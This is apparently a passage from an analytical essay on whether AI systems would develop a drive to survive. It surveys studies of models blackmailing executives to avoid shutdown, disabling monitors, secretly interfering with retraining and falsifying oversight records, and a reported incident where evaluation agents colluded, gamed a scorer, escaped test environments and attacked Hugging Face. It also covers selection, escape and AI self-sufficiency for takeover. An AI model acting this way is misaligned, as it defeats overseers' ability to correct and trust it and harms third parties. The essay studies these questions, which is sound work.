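Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the models' choices, and that one study of one task is weak evidence of how future systems would behave in a catastrophe. Chin reports that Palisade tested a robot in December 2025 and again saw some resistance to shutdown, which an instruction to allow shutdown reduced but did not eliminate.

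### Blackmail in a fictional company

In tests in 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers an ordinary office task and access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made the threats less common but did not stop them. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour outside its tests.

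Either a drive to survive or a wish to protect the task would explain the blackmail, but Anthropic's researchers now favour an explanation closer to imitation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model did not use software tools. They think that when Claude acted as an agent in an unfamiliar situation, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AI characters behave, much of it probably from science fiction.

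The researchers tested this idea in two ways. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A drive to survive seems unlikely to depend on a name. The researchers also trained models on invented stories about AI systems that behaved well, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

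This second result is weaker evidence about the cause than it may appear. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin does not cause them, and good stories might likewise correct a fault that did not come from bad ones. The experiment does show that stories can strongly influence how a model acts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports the reverse effect in models trained on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, the models argued for keeping themselves in service, pointing to unfinished work and the experience they had built up with their users. One response that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation made many arguments but contained no refusal or deception. So a model can learn something like a preference for survival from text,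 just as it learns the human values that reassured Heylighen.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that examples of good conduct had little effect unless they included reasons. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to do wrong in similar scenarios, and its average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

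The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on Anthropic's test of such misconduct. These scores may overstate the improvement for two reasons. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Sonnet 4.5, after which its rate of blackmail rose from zero to about 7 per cent. The intervention could have had other effects too, but part of the improvement may have come from models behaving better when they recognised a test.

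### Were the tests written to produce the result?

Critics say the testers determined the outcome in advance. Chin notes that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options from their scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the purpose of the blackmail exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. This is a reason to be wary of treating how often the results occurred as a forecast, though it does not make the results false.

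Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published in April 2026, develops the criticism with a case that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described in a lecture. A chatbot learned that a different version would replace it and copied itself to another server. Hinton concluded that it really did not want to be shut down. But transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research show that the testers had told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". They had also given it information about how it might copy itself and an email saying that the company was about to replace it because the company no longer wanted that goal.

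Apollo's figures support part of the criticism. According to Chin, OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 per cent of tests, and tried to disable a monitoring system in about 5 per cent. Without the forceful instructions, it tried to disable monitoring in under 1 per cent of tests. Apollo was testing whether the model could recognise and carry out such a plan, and did not claim that it would normally do so.

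When Quanta asked Hinton whether Claude had a survival instinct, he replied that an agent able to set its own subgoals would realise it had to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This is the coffee robot's reasoning, and it is a more modest claim than his remark that such systems "want to survive like we do". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that people do not reason this way, since somebody going to fetch a cup of coffee does not first make sure that nobody can stop her. Mitchell is right about people, who usually know that the coffee is not worth a fight, but a model that has just read that nothing but its goal matters has been given a reason to weigh things differently.

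The criticism is therefore a strong objection to the claim that models spontaneously wish to live. It is a weaker defense of premise 3, because forceful instructions are one way people give machines goals, and the coffee robot's goal also came from a person. Mitchell herself warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role.

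Quanta also consulted the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works in the tradition of Varela and autopoiesis. He thinks a machine that really cared about existing would put its own existence before its users' goals. It might put off a task that would make it overheat, or refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too dangerous. None of the tested models behaved like this. They resisted shutdown mostly to do what somebody had asked rather than to protect themselves.

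Whether an AI system can copy itself is a separate question from whether it is inclined to. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of the tasks needed to replicate across the internet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) recorded a rise in the best success rates from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. These were separate tasks in controlled settings, and the Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete a series of such tasks undetected. If replication took six steps and a model had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each one, it would complete all six less than 5 per cent of the time, though a model that could retry failed steps would do better. Because the testers ask for the behaviour, the results don't show whether a model would attempt it unprompted. They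 matter mainly because an escaped copy would be hard to recall and because copying could allow AI systems to evolve.

### Loyalty to a role and to other models

Researchers can also ask models directly whether they want to keep running, but training may have taught the models which answer people like to hear. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios about whether to replace an AI system with a newer one that scored higher on tests, by about two percentage points on average. Each model judged the same scenario twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when it had that role but replacing it when it had the other.

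The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4, and most models were above 40 per cent. When playing the old system, models often invented drawbacks of switching that they dismissed as negligible when playing the new one. A model that chose at random with equal odds each time would score 25 per cent, so the lower rates mean little by themselves. But random choices would also produce the opposite reversal a quarter of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues found it extremely rare.

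The models were clearly biased, but "self-preservation" may be the wrong name for it. Nothing would have happened to the real Grok 4 whichever system it recommended, and it argued as readily for installing a new system as for keeping an existing one. It may have been arguing for the role it was given, as a barrister does for a client. Extra reasoning also reduced the bias in a small Qwen model, from 85.6 per cent when it answered at once to 41.6 per cent when it reasoned first. If the bias came from working out that survival is useful, more reasoning should have increased it.

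*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a very small model had to choose between KEEP and STOP. The test counts KEEP as avoiding shutdown, but the paper cautions that this choice does not demonstrate a motive to survive.

Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models took steps to keep other models running, a behavior the researchers call "peer preservation". The researchers thought the models might be reproducing a human tendency to protect others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to care about its own future.

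Lynch and colleagues found something similar in the summer of 2026, when they tested models from six companies as agents in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a fictional research team wanted to train a model in a way that the agent believed would remove the model's ability to withdraw its consent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 total runs, though many stopped or altered the work without permission and told the team. The results aren't a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures and had developed this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

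The same group ran a second experiment with a better control. Models had to record whether another AI had obeyed its operator, and they learned that developers would retrain any AI marked as disobedient to stop it refusing such requests. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and GPT-5.4 in none. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that an "obedient" label led to retraining, none of the three gave a wrong label in 30 runs. The Claude models had apparently falsified the record to protect behaviour they judged right.

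Advocates of instrumental convergence predict that an agent will try to stop people from changing its goals. Here the models protected another system's values, which suggests that they were acting on those values directly, without first reasoning about their own survival. This is a different kind of difficulty for premise 3, because a system may oppose people over something it has learned to favour, even when its own survival is not at stake.

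### The attack on Hugging Face

Researchers invented the situations in all of these experiments, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models had reduced safeguards and that most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI used only internally.

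METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts covering 7 to 13 July. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026) and organised themselves into a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others.

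*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent started the board on 8 July after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and they soon had a method of cheating that worked for every task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated. They spent much of the next several days trying to make stolen answers look legitimate.

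About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. The investigators read the reasoning the agents wrote while working. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted answers to particular tasks, passwords, or shared computing resources. This agrees with OpenAI's early statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

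Some of the agents' behaviour would be very strange if they had been trying to survive. They recruited "sacrificial" agents, which deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. The recruits had often already seen a forbidden answer, and so expected to fail, or had nearly used up their computing budget. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent was asked to accept "permadeath", a video-game term for a character's permanent death.

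The agent that had started the board also handed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The coffee robot had no reason to protect its off switch when a second robot could fetch the coffee, and this agent seems to have treated its own replacement the same way.

Self-sacrifice does not rule out every survival motive. A honeybee that stings an intruder usually dies, but its death helps protect the hive. Most of the agents ran on the same model, so each agent's sacrifice could be seen as serving its copies. But the copies gained information about a scoring system, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the model's continued existence was in danger or that the agents were trying to protect it.

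The pursuit of a good score explains these events better, and more simply, than the pursuit of survival as a means to a task. On this explanation, the agents treated everything else, including their own runs, as a possible means to a good score. Their mistaken beliefs about the scorer also contributed. An agent with no chance of passing would lose nothing by helping the others, but its own score gave it no reason to help. Imitation may help to explain why the agents cooperated, since the models had learned from text full of people who make sacrifices for a team.

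According to premise 3, things without needs lack three motives, and the attack is evidence about one of them, the motive to gather resources. The agents gathered resources, including access to other people's computers, although nothing suggests that they needed these for their own good. They showed no sign of wanting to displace anybody, and Greenblatt notes that they rarely seemed motivated even to deceive humans, since most of their deception was aimed at the scorer. They harmed Hugging Face because they thought its systems held something useful. A defender of the tool argument can fairly say that this is far from an attempt to run the world. But hundreds of agents cooperated over several days towards an end that no person had chosen, and this did not depend on any of them having a life to lose.

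The evidence is limited because an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it, and the investigators studied only one week. Greenblatt reports that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

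One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Chin similarly argues that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for a long project, but a persistent one may treat a person's attempt to shut it down as another setback. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem simply by removing persistence, because it is a large part of what their customers pay for.

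The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones and find out what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them.

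## Whether selection could favour AI systems that persist

Zador and LeCun argued that machines would have no urge to survive because, unlike animals, they have not been through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks machines have begun to go through it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition between AI systems will tend to leave the selfish ones with the most influence, whatever their makers intended. If he is right, premise 2 may be true only of early AI systems, and it could stop being true without anyone deciding to change it.

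### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection doesn't require DNA or even life. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine?*, their reply to Hendrycks. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in whatever causes those differences (heredity). Without heredity, the young of fast rabbits would be no faster than other young rabbits, so foxes could keep eating the slow ones forever without rabbits getting any faster.

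Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three conditions. Boudry (2025) gives examples in *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter account for general readers: GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek differ from one another, GPT-3 descended from GPT-2, and the market keeps the successful systems and drops the rest.

Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread. He imagines companies giving their agents goals along with rules, where one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever a crime would help it and go unnoticed, and rival companies copy it. Other agents last longer because they are hard to remove. They might run part of a power grid, persuade their overseers that an off switch makes them less reliable, or take on human traits that make people feel sorry for them. Hendrycks calls such traits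 selfish. He thinks careful developers could not prevent their spread just by building altruistic agents, because other developers' less altruistic agents would outcompete those agents. He presents this as a speculative story, though he thinks it is more realistic than the optimistic one he also tells.

### What a small advantage does

Suppose 1 per cent of the running copies of an AI agent belong to a variant that multiplies 5 per cent faster than the others. At the start there is one copy of the variant for every 99 ordinary copies. Each generation multiplies this ratio by 1.05, so after n generations it is

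1.05ⁿ / 99

The variant makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. After another 94, it makes up 99 per cent.

This calculation does not depend on the variant wanting anything. It may spread because it is cheaper to run or because users recommend it to their friends. It doesn't even have to multiply faster, because selection can favour systems that persist just as it favours systems that spread. If people delete 10 per cent of the ordinary copies in each generation but only 5.5 per cent of the variant's, perhaps because its users have grown fond of it, the ratio again rises by 5 per cent per generation (0.945 / 0.9 = 1.05).

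If people can recognise the faster variant and remove 10 per cent of its copies in each generation, but none of the ordinary ones, the ratio of faster to ordinary copies is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 each generation, so it falls. After 94 generations, only about one copy in 20,000 belongs to the variant. Removing just under 5 per cent per generation would be enough to stop the variant's share from growing. The removal has to be selective, because deleting 10 per cent of all copies would leave the variant's advantage intact.

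The variant's numbers can also rise while its share falls. If the ordinary copies doubled every generation, the variant would grow by 89 per cent per generation despite the removals. To reduce its numbers, people would have to remove more than half of its copies each generation.

How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. With one new model a year, 94 generations would take 94 years, but an agent that copied itself every hour would complete them in about four days. Hendrycks expects that several generations of AI could eventually pass within minutes. At any of these speeds, the result depends on who decides which copies to make and whether anyone can remove unwanted ones.

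### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that we can infer from this whether AI systems will become selfish. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several scales, from marginal to typical cases of Darwinian evolution. In typical cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, a small change in design usually makes a small difference to success, and success depends on an individual's own features more than on luck. Empires are a marginal case because they have no clear offspring, although some grow at the expense of others. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves but do not mutate.

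AI designers can replace a whole design at once, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. Companies also borrow improvements from one another, so a new model may inherit features from many earlier ones, including competitors' models. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as these lines of descent mix. They also criticise Hendrycks for not saying whether the variation in AI systems will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes.

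The point about shared improvements is weaker than Boudry and Friederich suggest. They acknowledge that bacteria also exchange genes between distant lineages, which is one way bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to AI, which might find and add useful code without waiting for a lucky mutation. Sharing makes the evolution of AI less like that of animals, but it could also make it faster, and it could spread harmful traits as well as helpful ones.

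Boudry and Friederich argue that the most important difference is foresight. Aircraft engineers use trial and error, but they also understand aerodynamics, so they can predict which changes will work. People can use foresight both to produce new variants and to choose which to keep, and the choosing matters more. Even if every change to a model were random, its developers could still keep only the versions they liked.

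Lewontin's conditions can be met whether or not anyone does the selecting, so they apply to dog breeding as well as to evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that AI undergoes natural selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only when selection is blind, with nobody choosing. The objection is sound, so Hendrycks needs a separate argument that human choices will favour the same traits as blind selection would. He attempts to provide one with his argument from competition.

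### Domestication

Domestication is selection in which people decide which variants to copy. Dogs had varied, inherited traits and reproduced at different rates, as Lewontin's conditions require. But breeders killed the dogs that attacked people or stopped them from breeding, so most breeds became friendly. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

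They add that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. But a weapon that turned on its owners would be useless to the army.

Domestication also has limits. Boudry notes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle, which still kick when people try to slaughter them. AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because their systems have no wild ancestors, but language models learn from the writing of people, who have an instinct for self-preservation too.

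Heylighen's point that people select AI for its usefulness supports Boudry and Friederich, since a system that resisted being switched off would be less useful. But customers also pay for persistence at a task, and a company that chooses the agents that complete the most tasks might unintentionally choose those best at getting around obstacles, including the company's own restrictions. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a similar process, in which people changed a breed without intending to, just by keeping the animals they liked best.

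Heylighen himself discusses a reason selecting for usefulness can go wrong. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, as when teachers raise exam scores by drilling their pupils for the exam. Developers have to select for test scores and customer ratings because they can't select directly for usefulness or honesty, and a system may do well on those measures for the wrong reasons.

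### Competition and pretence

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not force developers to accept dangerous traits. They point out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, so an airline that neglects it can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the company's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, partly because of strict regulation.

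Boudry and Friederich accept that AI differs from these technologies. It has so many uses that regulators may not be able to list all the ways it could fail, and even its designers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes, although some of their experiments produced poisonous potatoes.

The comparison with airlines is also weak because AI agents can harm people who did not choose them. Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen the agents that attacked it. Airline passengers can die in a crash, so their choices push airlines towards safety. Customers have less reason to pay to protect other people, so the argument depends on regulation and liability as well as on what customers want.

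A more direct objection is that an AI system might pretend to be docile so that people would keep copying it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would do this only if it was already selfish, so pretence cannot explain how selfishness began. A Darwinian explanation would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without its developers noticing and selecting against the trait.

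Selfishness cannot originate in pretence, but it could come from training or human writing, for example, and selection could then preserve it. Suppose some versions of a model resist shutdown during tests and others resist only when they are not being tested. Developers who reject every version that fails will remove the first kind and keep the second. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that deception brings a language model no benefit, because deceiving anyone once it is in use does not affect its future spread. But deceiving its developers before then may well help it spread, since they are more likely to release a model that passes their tests and to build the next one from it.

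### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich concede an important part of Hendrycks's case. Domestic animals go feral when they escape and breed without human control. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision in the same way, and the copies varied and competed for computing power and money, blind selection could take over. Over many generations, the systems might come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich think this would be gravely dangerous and that people must keep control over which AI systems get copied to prevent it.

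They do not think that losing control would always lead to blind selection. They see no reason why a very intelligent AI would submit to clumsy trial and error when it might plan its successors instead. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likewise distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, from two other kinds. One is Lamarckian evolution, in which later systems inherit what earlier ones learned, and the other is evolution in which AI agents direct the search for improvements.

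This weakens the argument from natural selection but offers people little protection. An AI that chose its successors would choose them by its own standards and might prefer systems that shared its goals, a tendency that advocates of instrumental convergence predict.

Experiments with simple programs have shown that blind selection can also produce harmful behaviour without producing anything like a motive. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes Tierra, a virtual world in which the ecologist Thomas Ray let small programs copy themselves with occasional errors. The only pressure was to copy quickly. The programs became shorter, because a short program takes less time to copy, and some began to use other programs' copying code. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, programs that exploited these parasites then appeared, as did defences against the parasites.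 Ray had not planned any of this, but he had written the original self-copying program and created the world in which it ran.

The parasites in Tierra had no goals. They spread, as viruses do, because their instructions led to more copies of them. This is evidence against premise 6, that only something with a motive to replace people would replace them. If a population of AI systems kept taking the electricity and computers that people depend on, it could displace people whether or not any of the systems wanted to.

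### Evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels believe this kind of evolution may soon begin. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, they distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, success means spreading in an open environment, and people gradually lose control. These scenarios resemble what Boudry and Friederich call domestication and going feral.

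Müller and colleagues are less confident than Boudry and Friederich that breeders can stay in control. Farmers selected cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape or deceive them. Boudry replied in May 2026 in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, an article for the magazine Quillette, and in a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He pointed out that chess computers have become more capable for decades without becoming any harder to control.

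Boudry is right that greater ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But the chess comparison is little help in judging whether people could control an agent that did try to escape. A chess program can only choose chess moves, and getting better at chess doesn't teach it to break into computers, whereas an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at finding security flaws.

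Müller and colleagues also argue that imperfect control selects for whatever can evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In the earlier example, removing 10 per cent of the variant's copies per generation was more than enough to make it decline. But if a new version copied itself just as quickly and escaped three-quarters of the removals, it would lose only 2.5 per cent per generation. Its ratio to the ordinary copies would rise by about 2.4 per cent each generation, and it would grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 196 generations. People would have to improve their detection methods before then.

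*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, therefore calls for "absolute and complete" human control of AI reproduction. This is stricter than the calculation requires for any single variant, since modest removal can be enough. Müller and colleagues argue that evolving systems would keep producing new variants, and that one that escaped detection could undo earlier successes. They also stress that a system doesn't have to be intelligent to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates animals far more complex than itself.

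Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently. People have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, and he thinks that docile AI systems could help hunt down feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But parasites need their hosts, so the comparison is reassuring only while AI systems need people. Competitors for the same resources have less reason for restraint, and Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans drove several large animal species to extinction. He considers this an exception, because the animals were much less intelligent than humans and feral AI would face competition from domesticated AI.

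In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July 2026, Müller and colleagues argue that the possible collapse of society justifies precautions even if the danger is uncertain. Boudry objects that precautions can also do harm, and gives the example of opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from air pollution. Even so, he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They disagree mainly about how close AI systems are to evolving without human control.

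### Who controls copying now

People still control most of the process. Companies decide which models to train, which versions to keep and when to withdraw them. Even where AI agents do much of the research, people supervise it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that improves coding agents, is the closest thing to self-directed evolution in the debate. It selects an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people are still the breeders, because they chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents the program goes on to modify. He seems right about this system, but it also shows that people can automate every individual selection while controlling only the standard for selection.

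Openly released models are harder to classify. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download, copy and modify it. Müller and colleagues argue that this resembles an ecosystem more than a farm, because many people select for different things. A social media company may favour a model that keeps users online, and a criminal may favour one that gets past security filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, since medieval farmers also developed their crops without a central plan. The variety of people's aims may even make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction.

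Boudry is right that a person who copies a model is still choosing to copy it. But selection depends on removing copies as well as making them. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw a dangerous version from all its customers. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. Open release therefore removes one of the main ways to stop a harmful variant from spreading, even though it does not make AI feral.

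There is less evidence of AI systems controlling their own copying. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, but they accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Evolution also requires the copies to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. The dispute over how close AI systems are to evolving will be hard to settle without an agreed measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess the whole system around a model, because a model that cannot evolve by itself might do so when combined with software that copies, changes and tests it.

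Zador and LeCun's claim that AI has no evolutionary history of fighting to survive is largely correct for now, but only as long as people control which systems multiply. Any population of AI systems that escaped that control would still need computers, which people currently build, power and repair.

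## What an AI population would need to sustain itself

Premise 4, that AI systems depend on people for power, chips and repair, would stop being true if machines took over all of that work. In *Self-sufficient AI*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) counts three things as part of a self-sufficient AI population: the chips the AI systems run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Such a population could keep growing even if every person suddenly died, until it approached hard physical limits.

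AI systems could be self-sufficient under this definition while people still worked alongside them, just as a house with enough solar panels and batteries can be independent of the electricity grid while still connected to it.

Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world. She chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly because it bears on extinction, since AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would not survive either. She suggests that a system attempting a takeover in the near future would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, which people could watch for.

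This gives an AI system with long-term plans a reason to keep people alive for now, but only if it understands its position. A system whose task ended within a week would lose nothing if the power failed a month later. Another system might attack too early because it overestimated what its robots could do. Premise 4 therefore does not imply that machines would never kill everyone.

### What the machines would have to do

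An AI population would need to keep its machines running. Power stations, cables, cooling systems and buildings all wear out, and Cotra compares maintaining them to the way a body constantly repairs itself. Robots would have to find and fix faults, eventually replace whole installations, and repair one another.

The AI systems would then have to make more copies of themselves. Copying a model's weights is quick, but each copy needs chips to run on. At first, the systems could fit more copies onto their existing chips by writing more efficient code or by training smaller models to imitate larger ones. Once they could fit no more, they would need more hardware. Cotra describes robots mining very pure quartz, making silicon wafers from it, etching circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and building data centres and power stations. These activities depend on each other, since chip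 factories need electricity, power stations need electronic controls, and the robots that run both need chips.

Over longer periods, the machines would have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran short. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and protect the grid from geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances the Sun causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Cotra thinks all this would require scientific discoveries well beyond what people have achieved. She imagines that AI systems might eventually run in microscopic machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

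That last requirement is more than replacement needs. Cotra describes a growing population, but one that stayed the same size could also run a society without people. It would need less new science, though it would still have to deal with depleted mines and unfamiliar breakdowns.

### Ability, deployment and control

AI systems might know how to do all of this and still not be self-sufficient. Cotra gives the example of a world in which AI could run robots that build and maintain power stations, but people still do most of the work. If everyone died, the grid might fail before the AI systems could build enough robots. This would be a problem if, for example, the grid would last a week and the robots would take a year to build. Cotra allows that the AI systems might find some creative way out.

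Her milestone therefore depends on both what AI can do and how widely people have deployed it. She thinks the difference between capability and deployment will not matter for long, because companies will race to automate their production as soon as AI can handle it. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree about whether self-sufficiency is close or may never come.

In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed measuring dependence by how much an industry's output would fall if people stopped working in it. Farm output would fall by 100 per cent, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle. She thinks yields would also fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers had to give up their machines. So machines can do most of the work in an industry that still depends completely on people.

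She defines "adequacy" as the first point at which machines could produce anything at all without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow an industry down more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached this point, since a person who helps a chess computer only makes it play worse.

AI systems could also gain control without becoming self-sufficient. Cotra thinks they could plausibly rule the world while people still did essential physical work, and that they might manipulate or coerce people into building the machines that would later make human labor unnecessary. Conversely, people could remain in charge of a self-sufficient AI population, for example by keeping the ability to switch it off. But they would lose the influence that comes from being able to withhold their labor, because the AI population would no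 longer need it.

Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure whether the remaining people are needed. A factory that ran for a month without staff would not prove that people are unnecessary, because some machines need a skilled repair only once every few years.

### Von Neumann's constructor

An older question is whether a machine can make another machine as complicated as itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA study, discusses several arguments that it can't. One is that an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Another is that the machine would need a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

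The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around the second problem in the late 1940s. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains his design, which has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape of instructions. The control unit first gives the tape to the building unit, which builds whatever machine the instructions describe. It then gives the tape to the copying unit, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The new machine receives the duplicate. If the tape describes all three units, the new machine can do everything the first could, including reproduce.

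The tape does not have to describe itself, because the copying unit can duplicate it without interpreting it. Cells use DNA in a similar way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Copying errors in von Neumann's tape would also pass to the next generation, so his machines could evolve, and some could build machines more complicated than themselves.

Von Neumann imagined a physical self-reproducing machine floating in a sea of spare parts. The machine would pick up a part, check whether its instruction tape called for that part, and either attach it or throw it back. He worked out a second version in much more detail, as a pattern on a grid of squares. It appeared after his death in a book edited and completed by Arthur Burks (von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*). The pattern and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, far too many for the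 computers of his time. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, described the first implementation of the grid design to run on a computer, with some simplifications.

Von Neumann showed that a machine that reproduces itself is logically possible. But he left out fuel and self-maintenance, and the physical machine he described built copies from ready-made parts. According to premise 4, AI systems depend on people for these same things, namely power, repair and parts such as chips.

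### NASA's lunar factory

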